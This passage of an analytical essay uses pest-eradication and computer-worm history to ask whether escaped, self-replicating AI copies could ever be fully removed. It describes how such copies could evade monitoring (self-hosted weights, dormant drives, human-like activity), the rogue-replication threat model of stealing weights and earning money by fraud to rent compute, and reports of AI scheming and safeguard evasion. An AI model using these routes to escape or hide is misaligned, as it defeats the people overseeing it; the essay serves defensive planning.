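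These barriers don't make complete success on the first attempt more likely. If an island had 20 separate areas and a team had a 95% chance of clearing each, it would have only a 36% chance of clearing all 20. But if it failed, it could return to the one or two areas where rats had survived. On an undivided island, the same few survivors could repopulate the whole island.

The team took care to reach every rat. Helicopters spread bait thinly over all the ice-free land, more densely where there were plants, and again along the shore. People baited the abandoned whaling stations by hand. Rats carried off so many pellets that some buildings later looked unbaited, and workers found large stores of pellets in drawers and under floors. They put down new piles of counted pellets, and when they checked them later, none were missing.

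The team began in late summer and aimed to finish in autumn, as a compromise between the seasons. Hunger makes rats more likely to take bait in winter, but snow could have buried it. In summer, newly weaned young might have started feeding after the pellets had gone. The poison also killed birds of several species, but all of those populations appear to have recovered within a few years.

Years after the first phase, a rat left tracks in fresh snow near the island's main base. It had probably arrived on one of two ships that had unloaded there days before, since brown rats rarely live long enough for it to have survived the baiting. The team spread more bait around the base and saw no further sign of the rat. The final survey, in 2017–18, used three detection dogs and more than 4,600 devices, such as chew sticks and tracking tunnels, and found no rodents. Dogs now check ships and cargo for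 rats.

South Georgia's isolation made much of this possible. The island has no farms or towns, few ships visit, and the rats had little food besides what the birds and plants provided. A campaign in a populated area has to deal with thousands of landowners and constant traffic.

### Australia's fire ants

Officials found red imported fire ants in Brisbane in 2001. Australia has been trying to eradicate them ever since, and they are still spreading in south-east Queensland. The ants have a painful sting and can damage crops, livestock and electrical equipment.

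In October 2026, officials found a fire ant nest at a Sydney freight hub (Beef Central, *Fire ant detection in Sydney raises concerns about Australian biosecurity*, 2026). They restricted the movement of high-risk material for kilometres around (The Queenslander, *Lockdown called after super pest found in city facility*, 2026). In November, they found another infestation at an industrial site in the suburb of Auburn (The Queenslander, *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced*, 2026).

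Experts believe that the two infestations came from different sources, and the state's agriculture minister said that the Auburn ants had probably arrived with an overseas import. If so, they are not evidence that ants escaped the Queensland programme. But Australia could remove every ant in Queensland and still not be free of them. Federal officers inspected nearly 350,000 sea and air cargoes in the last financial year, and some ants evidently got through.

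The Auburn nest may have been there for up to a year before anyone found it. It also contained several queens, which is rare even in Queensland. Such colonies can spread rapidly and start new nests nearby, so destroying the first nest was not enough, and the state set up a taskforce to look for others.

The federal government has put more than A$296 million into the current eradication programme. The national funding arrangements end in June 2027, according to the campaign page *Eradicate fire ants* by Sydney Knitting Nannas and Friends (2026). Fire ants will not be gone by then, so governments will have to decide again whether to continue.

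An eradication programme that never finishes can still be worth the money if it slows the spread. Australian Herald's *Invasive fire ants could cause 33 deaths a year in Australia* cites one estimate that fire ants could cost the country up to A$2 billion a year, and a report by the Australia Institute, a think tank, that warned of more than 30 deaths a year. At A$2 billion a year, delaying a national infestation by two months would save more than A$296 million. Both forecasts are for a widespread infestation, and nobody can observe how far the ants would have spread without the programme, so its benefit is uncertain. Still, a government that expects only to slow the ants should budget for permanent control, because ending the programme on a fixed date would give up much of the benefit.

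### What delay costs

Delay raises the cost of eradication mainly by letting the pest cover more ground. Tobin and colleagues had cost figures for 141 insect programmes and fitted this equation, with cost in millions of 2005 US dollars and area in square kilometres:

log₁₀(cost) = −0.254 + 0.416 × log₁₀(area)

Each tenfold increase in area multiplies the cost by about 2.6 and divides the odds of success by about 1.3. The table applies both results, starting from an invented 80% chance of success at one square kilometre.

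| Infested area | Typical cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | $0.6 million | 80% |
| 100 km² | $3.8 million | 70% |
| 10,000 km² | $26 million | 58% |

These figures are averages, and area explains only about half of the variation in cost. Failed programmes cost about as much as successful ones of the same size.

The chance of success falls surprisingly slowly as the infested area grows, especially compared with the decline for California's weeds. Selection could explain some of the difference. An agency is unlikely to attempt to eradicate a 10,000-square-kilometre infestation unless it has an unusually good tool, such as sterile flies, so the large programmes in the data probably had better tools than most. For an agency without such a tool, the chance of success probably falls faster than the table suggests.

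Pluess and colleagues also found that larger infestations were harder to eradicate, with only 32% of national campaigns succeeding. But the study found no clear effect of reaction time, which seems to contradict the usual advice to act fast. One reason may be that when a pest's arrival date was unknown, they counted from the date someone first recorded it. A team that started work a week after finding a ten-year-old infestation would therefore look fast. Also, about three-quarters of the campaigns began within a year, which left few slow ones for comparison. A later analysis of 173 campaigns, which Tobin and colleagues cite, did find that reaction time mattered.

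A mussel invasion in northern Australia shows how early detection can help eradication. In 1999 officials found black-striped mussels in a 12.5-hectare marina in Darwin, probably within six months of their arrival. They quickly quarantined the marina and treated it with bleach and copper sulphate, a drastic measure that would not have been possible along a coastline. Almost a decade later, nobody had seen the mussels there again.

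Treating every new population early can cost less than waiting to see which ones last. The main argument for waiting is that many would die out anyway, so treating them wastes money. But suppose one new insect population in ten would last, and that a lasting one spreads outwards by a kilometre a year. It would cover about 3 square kilometres after one year and 314 after ten. By the equation above, treating all ten populations while each covers one square kilometre would cost about $5.6 million. Waiting ten years and treating only the one that lasted would cost about $6.1 million, with a lower chance of success and a decade of damage.

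A pest that spreads at a steady speed covers four times the area if officials take twice as long to respond. An AI replicator that doubled every three days would grow fourfold during a six-day delay, so the case for acting early would be even stronger.

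## How can anyone show that nothing is left?

Nobody can prove that nothing is left, because any search can miss the last rat or weed. A search that finds nothing makes it more likely that the eradication succeeded, and pest managers can calculate by how much. The same calculation works for copies of an AI system if defenders can search the places where copies might be, but they can't search a disconnected drive in a cupboard, for example.

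### Turning clean surveys into a probability

Let p be the chance that a population had already gone before the surveys began. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that one survey finds the population if it is still there. If it is, n independent surveys will all miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. After n surveys that find nothing, the chance that the population has gone is therefore:

P(gone) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)ⁿ)

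Suppose a team has poisoned an island's rats and thinks there is a 50% chance that it killed them all. If any rats survived, each survey has a 30% chance of finding them. One survey that finds no rats would raise the team's confidence from 50% to only 59%. Ten such surveys would raise it to about 97%, because ten surveys would all miss surviving rats only about 2.8% of the time.

As with the tests planned for Martian samples, the starting estimate matters a great deal. These figures also assume a 30% detection probability.

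| Chance of success before the surveys | Clean surveys for 95% confidence | Clean surveys for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 20 |
| 50% | 9 | 13 |
| 90% | 3 | 7 |

The starting estimate should reflect how well the removal went. Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, imagine two identical islands, one completely covered with bait and the other with large gaps. If the same surveys find nothing on either, a manager should still be more confident that nothing is left on the first.

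The people who choose p have often just run the campaign, which gives them a reason to be optimistic. New Zealand guards against this in its programme to eradicate bovine tuberculosis, which brushtail possums carry and pass to cattle. *Roll-Back Eradication of Bovine Tuberculosis (TB) From Wildlife in New Zealand* (Nugent, Gormley and colleagues, 2018) explains that managers simulate the effect of years of possum control and set p to the share of simulations in which the disease dies out. They cap p at 0.90, even if the disease dies out in every simulation. Since they don't usually declare a zone free until the probability that it is free reaches 0.95, they also have to look for the disease in the field.

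Managers declared 174 zones free in this way between 2011 and 2018. Nugent and colleagues expected the disease to have reappeared in five to ten of them by then, but it had reappeared in none. Their forecast looks too high, because they also expected a reappearance to take four or five years to detect, and the zones had been free for only 3.8 years on average. Perhaps four cases should have come to light, but even then the chance of seeing none would be only about 2%. The declarations were therefore probably more reliable than the 95% threshold implies, partly because many zones had far more surveillance than they needed.

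As on an island divided by glaciers, success can be likely in each area but unlikely in all of them together. If each of New Zealand's 800 or so zones were 95% likely to be clear, the chance that all of them were clear would be almost zero. New Zealand's programme therefore continues cheap surveillance after it declares a zone clear, mainly by testing cattle and inspecting carcasses. If a team were 95% confident that it had cleared an AI worm from each of 50 networks, the chance that it had cleared all 50 would be only 8%.

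### Where the detection probability comes from

Governments that want to export livestock often have to show that their country is free of a disease, using evidence from farmers, vets and slaughterhouses. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, quantified this evidence with scenario trees, which set out the steps from an infected animal to a confirmed case and give each step a probability.

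For example, a farmer might notice and report a sick cow half the time, a vet might take a sample in 80% of those cases, and the laboratory might detect the disease in 90% of samples. Together these steps would find the infection 36% of the time. If slaughterhouse inspectors had a separate 25% chance of finding it, the whole system would find it 52% of the time. The true figure would be lower if farmers who ignored sick cows also avoided official slaughterhouses. The method can adjust for this kind of dependence.

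Choosing the right thing to test can make surveillance much cheaper. In New Zealand, wild pigs readily catch tuberculosis from infected possums and roam much more widely, so one uninfected pig is evidence that the possums across a large area are uninfected too.

Researchers can also measure detection directly. *Field quantifications of probability of detection and search patterns* estimates that a trained dog has about an 80% chance of finding yellow crazy ants in one assessment of a site, or over 95% if each pass near a nest counts as a separate opportunity. The higher figure is less certain, since a dog that misses a nest because it is deep underground will probably miss it on the next pass too.

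The same problem affects the formula, which assumes that each survey's result is independent of the others. A rat that avoids traps in January will probably avoid them in February, so ten trapping surveys may provide little more evidence than one. Ramsey and colleagues recommend mixing methods, including cameras, which can record an animal that never touches a trap.

### When to stop looking

Many programmes declare success after a set period without a detection. According to Ramsey and colleagues, a common rule is two years for animals and three to five years for weeds. The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) lifted a fire-ant quarantine from a New Mexico county after three consecutive years of clean surveys, according to its *2025 annual report field crop and rangeland ecosystem pests*. Waiting gives any survivors time to breed until they are easier to find. But a fixed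 wait doesn't account for how hard anyone searched or how much it would cost to declare success wrongly.

In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) called it "fanciful" to think anyone can be sure that a species is gone. They proposed ending a programme when further surveys would cost more than the damage they could be expected to prevent.

As a simplified example, suppose a survey costs $20,000 and has a 30% chance of finding survivors if any remain, and a wrong declaration would cost $2 million. Another survey is worth its cost if the chance that the pest is still there, multiplied by 30% and by $2 million, exceeds $20,000, which is true while that chance is above 3.3%. A team that initially put the chance at 50% would stop after ten surveys in a row found nothing.

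If a wrong declaration would cost $200 million, the team would stop after 23 surveys. A hundredfold increase in that cost adds only 13 surveys, because each survey cuts the remaining chance of missing the pest by 30%. This is encouraging for efforts to contain dangerous replicators, but only if the surveys are independent and can reach every hiding place.

The rule's result depends heavily on how a team estimates the chance that the pest survives. Regan and colleagues applied it to bitterweed, the plant that took Australia 39 years to eradicate, and found that the programme had been cautious about when to stop. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* (Rout and McCarthy, 2008) analysed the same data but estimated the plant's chance of survival from the dates of past sightings. It recommended stopping after 11 years without a sighting, whereas Regan and colleagues'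 method gave three. The harm from stopping too early is also hard to estimate when it includes the loss of a native species or of the public's trust.

### The survivors on Lord Howe Island

Lord Howe Island lies about 600 kilometres off the Australian mainland and has around 450 permanent residents. In 2019 its managers spread poison across the island to kill an estimated 150,000 rats and 210,000 mice, and by October they could find no more. Residents later reported more than 80 possible sightings, but staff followed them up and confirmed none.

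On 14 April 2021 a resident reported two more rats, and this time a detection dog led its handler to a warm nest in a tree. According to Sprawson's account of the response, staff brought in five dogs, 125 cameras and more than a thousand other devices. They still needed eight days to find another rat, although the main group was living only a few hundred metres away. By August they had caught 96 rats.

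Frankham (2026), in *Genetic assessment of the introduced rats found on Lord Howe Island*, found from DNA that the rats were closely related to one another and descended from a few members of the original population. Those few had survived the poison, and nobody had confirmed a sign of them for 18 months. Officials had at first suspected that the rats came from the mainland, according to *Two rats caught on Lord Howe Island two years after eradication attempt*, published by ACAP, an international agreement to protect albatrosses and petrels.

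Lord Howe Island Board's *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project* (2025) calls the declaration of success premature. ACAP's *Australia’s Lord Howe Island is declared free of introduced rats and mice* (2023) says that the rats were found a few months before the end of the usual two-year wait. If so, the two-year wait was long enough to detect them, but a one-year wait would not have been. Having people on the island also helped, because a resident noticed the rats before any device detected them.

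The formula also assumes that surveys produce no false alarms, which is a simplification, as the unconfirmed sightings show. Most of the reports were probably mistakes, but some may have been correct, because rats were on the island all along. If a team dismisses every uncertain report, its records will understate the evidence that rats remain.

After the last capture, another two-year wait began. In July 2023 staff made more than 950 checks of tracking tunnels, cameras and chew cards, and searched with dogs. They found nothing, and the Board concluded that there were "almost certainly" no rodents left.

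### Seeds that outlast the surveys

A surveyor may find no weeds in a field even though their seeds are still alive in the soil. The United States has fought witchweed, a parasite of corn and other crops, in the Carolinas since the 1950s. Each plant produces up to 50,000 dust-like seeds, which can survive in the soil for a decade or more. If a plant left 50,000 seeds and half the remaining seeds died each year, it would take about 16 years for the average number of survivors to fall below one.

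Officials have been trying to clear the last 1% of witchweed-infested land for more than 20 years. In March 2003, an APHIS factsheet reported that 99% of the infested land was clear and described eradication as within reach (APHIS 2003). Seven years later, the Weed Science Society of America's *50-Year War Against Witchweed May Be Nearing Its Final Skirmish* (WSSA 2010) quoted the programme's manager as saying, "We're 99 percent of the way there." About 2,000 acres were still infested. In July 2024, APHIS (2024) listed 2,530 acres still under regulation, but regulated land may include fields that are already clean, so the higher figure doesn't show that the weed has spread again. A year later, APHIS's *Witchweed* page listed the weed in seven counties, down from 38.

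The programme's one way to remove seeds that surveyors can't see is to inject ethylene gas into the soil. The gas makes the seeds sprout with no host plant to attach to, which WSSA calls "suicide germination". Crews must still know which fields to treat.

### The copy that no survey can reach

A saved copy of an AI model's weights can stay dormant for longer than a seed, and nothing can expose it the way ethylene makes some dormant seeds germinate. On a disconnected drive, the copy sends no traffic and uses no computing power. A network search cannot detect it, so even a thousand clean searches provide no evidence that it is gone.

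This limits how confident anyone can be. Let h be the chance that, if any copies survive, all of them are somewhere no survey can reach. However many clean surveys defenders carry out, their confidence can't rise above:

Maximum confidence = p / (p + (1 − p)h)

With p at 0.5 and h at 10%, defenders' confidence that no copies remain can reach at most about 91%. Ten surveys that find nothing, each with a 30% chance of detecting any copies within reach, would bring it to 89%, so further searching could add only about two percentage points.

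| Chance that any survivors are all out of reach | Maximum if p is 0.5 | Maximum if p is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 67% | 94.7% |

To get past the limit, defenders would have to make the original removal more thorough or gain access to the hidden places, for example by seizing drives from whoever launched the replicator. Asking whether any copy is left hardly makes sense for an open-weight model, because thousands of people may lawfully hold the file. Defenders could only try to show that no unauthorised copy is running.

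It is much easier to show that no running copies are left if those copies multiply. Suppose a search has only a 1% chance of finding any particular copy. It would nearly always miss a single copy, but a replicator that doubled every three days would have about 1,000 copies after 30 days. If each copy had an independent chance of being found, the search would miss them all only about once in 30,000 times. Copies of the same program may share whatever hides them, which would make missing them all more likely. Even so, a month without a detection would be fairly good evidence that no population was growing at that rate, but almost no evidence about stored copies that weren't running.

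### What defenders can search

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and AI safety, listed 12 kinds of trace, and rated how feasible each is to monitor. Four of these traces show how much a search for copies could miss.

| Trace | Feasibility | Copies it would miss |
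|---|---|---|
| Requests to companies that host AI models | Medium | Those that run their own weights |
| Unexpected connections or copying between computers | Low, but high with regulatory access | Stored copies, and those on private networks |
| Conversations that users post publicly | High | Those that nobody is talking to |
| Activity at a pace or for hours no human could keep up | Medium | Those that imitate human working patterns |

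Bollinger and colleagues have most confidence in the first, arguing that advanced AI systems have to send their reasoning through a few cloud providers. That may be true of the most capable models, but the worm that Guan and colleagues tested ran an open-weight model on the machines it had taken over, so it sent no requests to cloud providers. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as an agent moves from the cloud to local hardware.

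Researchers have already used public conversations with AI systems to find misbehaviour, though not copying. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour, such as deceiving users or evading safeguards. Outsiders can therefore find misbehaviour at scale, but a copy running unnoticed on someone's server has no user to post a transcript.

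Cloud companies could look for unexplained rentals of computing power. A replicator would be hard to spot, though, because one of the models that copied itself in Air and colleagues' experiment needs only a single processor, which rents for $1–2 an hour. Specialists also told Bollinger and colleagues that a rogue agent's computer use would be hard to tell apart from ordinary automated traffic.

Defenders could also search for the weights themselves. A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and an exact copy always has the same one. Finding a match for a company's secret weights on an outside machine would be strong evidence of a leak. But changing one number in the file, or compressing the model to fit a smaller device, changes the code. For open-weight models, most matches would be innocent. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and a worm had ten copies of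 it, only about one match in 10,000 would belong to the worm.

Biologists have a related difficulty, because DNA in a sample can come from dead organisms. Hulme, Beggs and colleagues (2023), in *Emerging advances in biosecurity to underpin human, animal, plant, and ecosystem health*, recommend testing for RNA instead, which can identify the living members of a community. A search for AI copies could similarly check whether a model is running as well as whether its file exists, but an idle model, unlike a dead organism, can be run again.

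The easiest place to start looking is an organisation's own systems, because it can search them without anyone's permission and compare what is running with what should be. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents an organisation believes it has shut down could persist as a "shadow population" that nobody oversees.

Even a system's owner may be slow to notice an attack. OpenAI identified the attack on its internal system 23 days after an agent first gained administrator access. If that delay were typical, the chance of detection would be about 4% a day. A week without a detection would then raise confidence that nothing is left from 50% to only 58%, while 90 days would raise it to about 98%. One incident is far too little to establish a rate, but it suggests that a few days without a detection are very weak evidence that nothing is left.

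Bollinger and colleagues relied on expert judgement to rate the feasibility of their methods, because they had no confirmed case of an AI system escaping control to test them on. New Zealand's possum programme suggests a way to measure how well such methods work. Before one poisoning operation, researchers fitted radio collars to 241 possums, and afterwards found that 99.6% of them had died. Defenders could similarly plant harmless, marked programs on machines whose owners had agreed, and count how many a search team found without being told where to look.

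If the team found 12 of the 40 planted programs, the best estimate of its chance of detecting each one would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17–47%. This estimate would apply only to programs like those planted, and a real replicator that tried to hide would be harder to find.

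## Can a digital replicator be eradicated?

Computer worms are the closest precedent for escaped AI systems, and few of the large ones have disappeared completely. In 1988, system administrators took days to clean up the Morris worm, the first to spread widely on the internet. But Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared 20 years later, was still spreading through industrial networks in 2026, long after its makers had abandoned it.

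Defenders have been much better at cutting worms off from the criminals who control them than at removing the copies. Cutting off the controller would be little help against an AI worm that runs its own model, because the worm doesn't need anyone to control it.

### How earlier worms ended

| Name | Appeared | Computers infected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | November 1988 | About 6,000 | Administrators removed it within days |
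| Slammer | January 2003 | At least 75,000 | Networks blocked most of its traffic within hours, but stray copies were still circulating in 2016 |
| Emotet | 2014 | 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021 | Police took it over in January 2021, and it was back by November |
| Mirai | August 2016 | About 600,000 at its peak | Its makers pleaded guilty in 2017, but its descendants kept spreading |

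The figure for the Morris worm, about a tenth of the internet at the time, was a rough guess. Most of the infected computers belonged to universities and laboratories, and nearly every one had an administrator who wanted the worm removed. Volunteers took the program apart and circulated fixes within about a day. Later worms often infected machines that nobody maintained.

The Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one copy would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes, so nobody could have stopped it while it was growing. It existed only in a computer's working memory, so a restart removed it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited six months earlier, but a computer without the patch could be reinfected within minutes of restarting.

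The Mirai malware infected cameras and home routers that still had their factory passwords. Its makers published the code in September 2016, and other criminals built their own versions. One of these, Aisuru, launched record-breaking attacks in 2025. Open-weight models pose the same problem, because anyone with a copy of the model can start a new population after defenders remove the old one.

Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers under one group's control. Police seized its servers and used them to send the infected computers a file that deleted the malware. Criminals later rebuilt Emotet by installing it through another botnet.

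Retadup, a worm that spreads on USB drives, has also returned. Police seized its servers in 2019, and Antipov (2026) reports in *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* that 850,000 computers were cleaned. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reports that the worm is now delivering a new version of another malicious program. That report came seven years after the clean-up, which is longer than most pest managers wait before declaring success.

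### The fight over Conficker's control addresses

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then a new version could also spread through USB drives and weak passwords, so the patch alone no longer kept it out. The worm also switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs.

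Every day, each infected computer used a formula to generate 250 new web addresses and tried to contact them. The attackers could send new instructions by registering any one of these addresses, so defenders had to block them all. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group. They used the formula to predict the addresses and registered or blocked them in advance.

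The group made small mistakes twice in March, and the attackers used them to update part of the botnet. The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected computers. If the group had missed one address in 100,000, the attackers would have had an opening about once every 400 days under the old version but every two days under the new one.

*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year. The group running it kept the attackers from using most of the botnet, but in April the botnet's updated computers installed a fake antivirus program, which close to a million people bought for $50–100.

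Blocking the addresses did not stop the worm from spreading, because a copy could infect another computer without instructions. The number of infected computers peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the group formed. Asghari and colleagues think the worm had run out of vulnerable computers.

### Counting the infected computers

The working group directed the blocked addresses to its own servers, known as a sinkhole, which logged every infected computer that tried to make contact. The sinkhole recorded most of the worm's population every day, which is far better surveillance than anyone has for rats or weeds.

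Even so, infected computers were hard to count because the logs recorded internet addresses, and one computer can use many. The logs contained 223 million addresses in 2009, far more than the number of infected computers. A German household's address typically changed every 24 hours, so one computer could look like seven over a week, while a Dutch household might keep the same address for months.

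Asghari and colleagues dealt with this by counting the addresses that appeared in an average hour. The method misses computers that are switched off, but it can still show how quickly the total is falling. The researchers left out India, where internet providers often put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where the data had long gaps.

Nearly a million computers were still infected with Conficker when Asghari and colleagues studied it, using data up to September 2014. The most recent worldwide estimate, from *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019), is up to 500,000.

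In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year after the peak. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. The later estimate suggests a slower decline of about 13% a year between 2014 and 2019. The two totals may not be comparable, but a slowdown would make sense if people had cleaned the easiest machines first.

### Did national clean-up campaigns help?

Several countries set up centres to help people clean their computers. Germany's identified infected customers, warned them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found no visible effect from these programmes on how far Conficker spread or how quickly it declined.

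The statistical test for the rate of decline gave a p-value of 0.54, so a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up about half the time even if the programmes had no effect. But only a handful of countries had such centres, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Germany's centre opened in 2010, after much of the country's response to Conficker had taken place.

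Internet providers may also have ignored Conficker because the working group had made it seem harmless. That would have been short-sighted, since a computer infected with one worm is often vulnerable to other infections. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking details, also appeared in Conficker's logs. A stricter day-by-day comparison gave 6%, still a large overlap given that each infection affected only a small share of internet users.

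A country's level of digital development and how much unlicensed software its people used together explained 78% of the variation in peak infection rates among users of vulnerable Windows versions. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their copy.

Much of the decline may have come from people buying new computers. In many countries, though, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so owners of infected computers apparently upgraded more slowly than average. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others had their computers reinfected soon after removing the worm.

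### Where old worms survive

Factories and power plants keep equipment for decades. Carhart and Hoff (2026) explain in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* that a control system installed in a refinery in 2003 may still run Windows XP. Replacing it can cost millions of dollars and require a long shutdown. Even when a patch exists, the operator may have only one or two chances a year to install it.

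Many companies discover worms in their networks when they first install monitoring. In *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), Carhart writes that it is not uncommon to find 10 to 70 different worms in one network. Conficker reached Germany's Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in 2016, an infection that Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) examines.

Clean-ups often fail because a contractor's laptop or USB drive reintroduces the worm. A careless clean-up can also do more harm than the worm if it interrupts a dangerous industrial process. Carhart and Hoff therefore include leaving the infection in place as one of three options, if the company formally accepts and monitors the risk.

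Isolation can even protect a worm. WannaCry, which caused disruption worldwide in 2017, stops spreading if it can reach a particular web address. A researcher slowed it on the open internet by registering that address, but it keeps spreading in factories with no internet connection because it can't reach the address from there. An off switch for an AI system would have the same weakness if it depended on a message getting through. A system that needed a regular signal to keep running would instead stop when it lost contact.

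### Would the same methods work on an AI worm?

Four methods have removed or disabled large numbers of infections, but each would be less effective against an AI worm that carries its own model.

| Method | Effect on ordinary worms | Difficulty with an AI worm |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | Prevent reinfection through a known flaw | It may be able to use a different flaw |
| Replacing old computers | Gradually removes the machines a worm can infect | New computers are better at running AI models |
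| Seizing control servers | Stops criminals from using the botnet | There may be no control server |
| Telling copies to delete themselves | Cleaned up Emotet and Retadup | Defenders need a way to send a command that copies will follow |

The third method would not work against the worm that Guan and colleagues tested in 2026. In *Import AI 467*, Clark quotes their warning that "no single point of control can be taken offline" to stop it.

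But defenders can disrupt a botnet that has no central server. Sality's infected computers pass information directly to one another, which helped the botnet survive for 23 years. *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted* (Arghire, 2026) reports that an international operation disrupted it in September 2026 by manipulating the lists that the computers used to find each other. *Après plus de 20 ans d’activité, l’un des plus vieux botnets* (Claessens, 2026) explains that the operation exploited the same network that had kept Sality running.

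An AI worm could have the same weakness if its copies work together, because they also need to find one another. Copies that work alone avoid this weakness, but then each needs a computer powerful enough to run the model. In either case, defenders have to remove the program from each machine.

Seizing servers may bring only a short pause. In December 2024, the German government seized the servers behind Badbox, a botnet of cheap Android devices such as TV boxes. Researchers revealed a successor three months later, and defenders have since redirected traffic from nearly 3 million infected devices, according to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. Zhou and Freeman ran an AI model on TV boxes of this general kind, so Badbox is evidence that the owners of millions of possible hosts don't notice an infection.

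Police now treat takedowns as ongoing work. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026) describes the fourth "season" of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against cybercrime services. In that season, police seized 235 servers and 257 web domains in November 2026.

### A population that pays its own way

An AI population might not need to break into computers. In November 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which considers how AI agents could build up a large population outside human control. The agents would first obtain a copy of their weights through theft, a leak or an open release. They would then earn money, perhaps by fraud, and use it to rent or buy processors. They could spread across many hidden sites, making it hard for the authorities to shut them all down. The researchers found no decisive barrier to any of these steps for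 sufficiently capable agents.

Patching would do little to stop such a population, and it would have no infected computers whose owners might notice it. Its growth would depend on profit. Suppose a copy needs one processor that rents for $1.50 an hour, or about $1,100 a month. A copy that earned $2,200 a month could pay for itself and one more, so the population would double every month. If earnings fell below $1,100, the population would shrink. Banks and cloud companies could therefore reduce its R by checking their customers more carefully. R might also fall as the population grew, since thousands of agents running the same fraud would compete for the same victims.

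In a May 2025 variation on the forecast *AI 2027*, self-replicating AI systems spread from mid-2026 and cause crises that push governments to cooperate. That timing now looks too early, since Zhou and Freeman judged in October 2026 that no full rogue replicator existed yet.

Governments might also struggle to work out whom to hold responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was behind the attack was a key need, because the international response depended on it. If the agents used an open-weight model, identifying the model would reveal very little about who had launched them.

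### Why AI copies might be easier to remove

AI models are far larger than ordinary worms. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted in a single network message. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment is 54 gigabytes, which would take 72 minutes to send over a 100-megabit connection. Slammer could have doubled about 500 times in that time if it had not run out of computers to infect. An AI worm that carries its own weights is therefore likely to spread slowly enough for people to respond, and they can look for the large transfers.

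Suitable hardware is also scarce. Clark notes that the model in the Toronto worm fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Few homes have such a processor, and companies that own them have good reason to monitor their use. If 20 of these machines ran the model for a thousand weaker ones, defenders could disable the whole group by cleaning the 20. Patches would also help, since each flaw they fix leaves fewer computers the worm can enter.

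These are good reasons to expect slower growth and a smaller population, but they don't guarantee eradication. Defenders could easily detect Conficker because infected computers regularly contacted servers they controlled, yet nearly a million infections remained after six years. Many owners had no strong reason to remove the worm. People would probably respond faster to an AI worm that did obvious damage, as they did to Slammer. A quiet one could last much longer, especially as smaller models improve and run on devices that nobody monitors.

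### Emergency options

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival.

**Destroying electronics.** High-altitude nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Each explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The result is very uncertain because buildings provide shielding. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded too. The pulses could also cripple the power grid that people would need to fight back, and other countries might mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack.

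**Shutting down the internet.** The system that turns website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all 13 servers shut down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Stopping traffic between the largest networks would require controlling many companies outside the United States. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10–20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some routes would remain.

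Shutting down the internet would contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to coordinate the clean-up offline. A shutdown might still help by dividing the copies into separate groups, as glaciers divided the rats on South Georgia. But defenders would have to clear every group before reconnecting them, and the WannaCry worm has survived for years in isolated networks.

**Releasing other programs.** One kind of program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another kind would find and delete the AI's copies. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. The programs that delete copies could draw on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered devices. But a program independent enough to defeat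 the AI might itself be hard to control.

Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, is a small precedent for using one digital replicator to remove another. It deleted the Blaster worm and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and plan their responses together before a crisis. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating a network. Defenders would probably try these measures first. Such measures would have the best chance of working while the copies were few and in known places.

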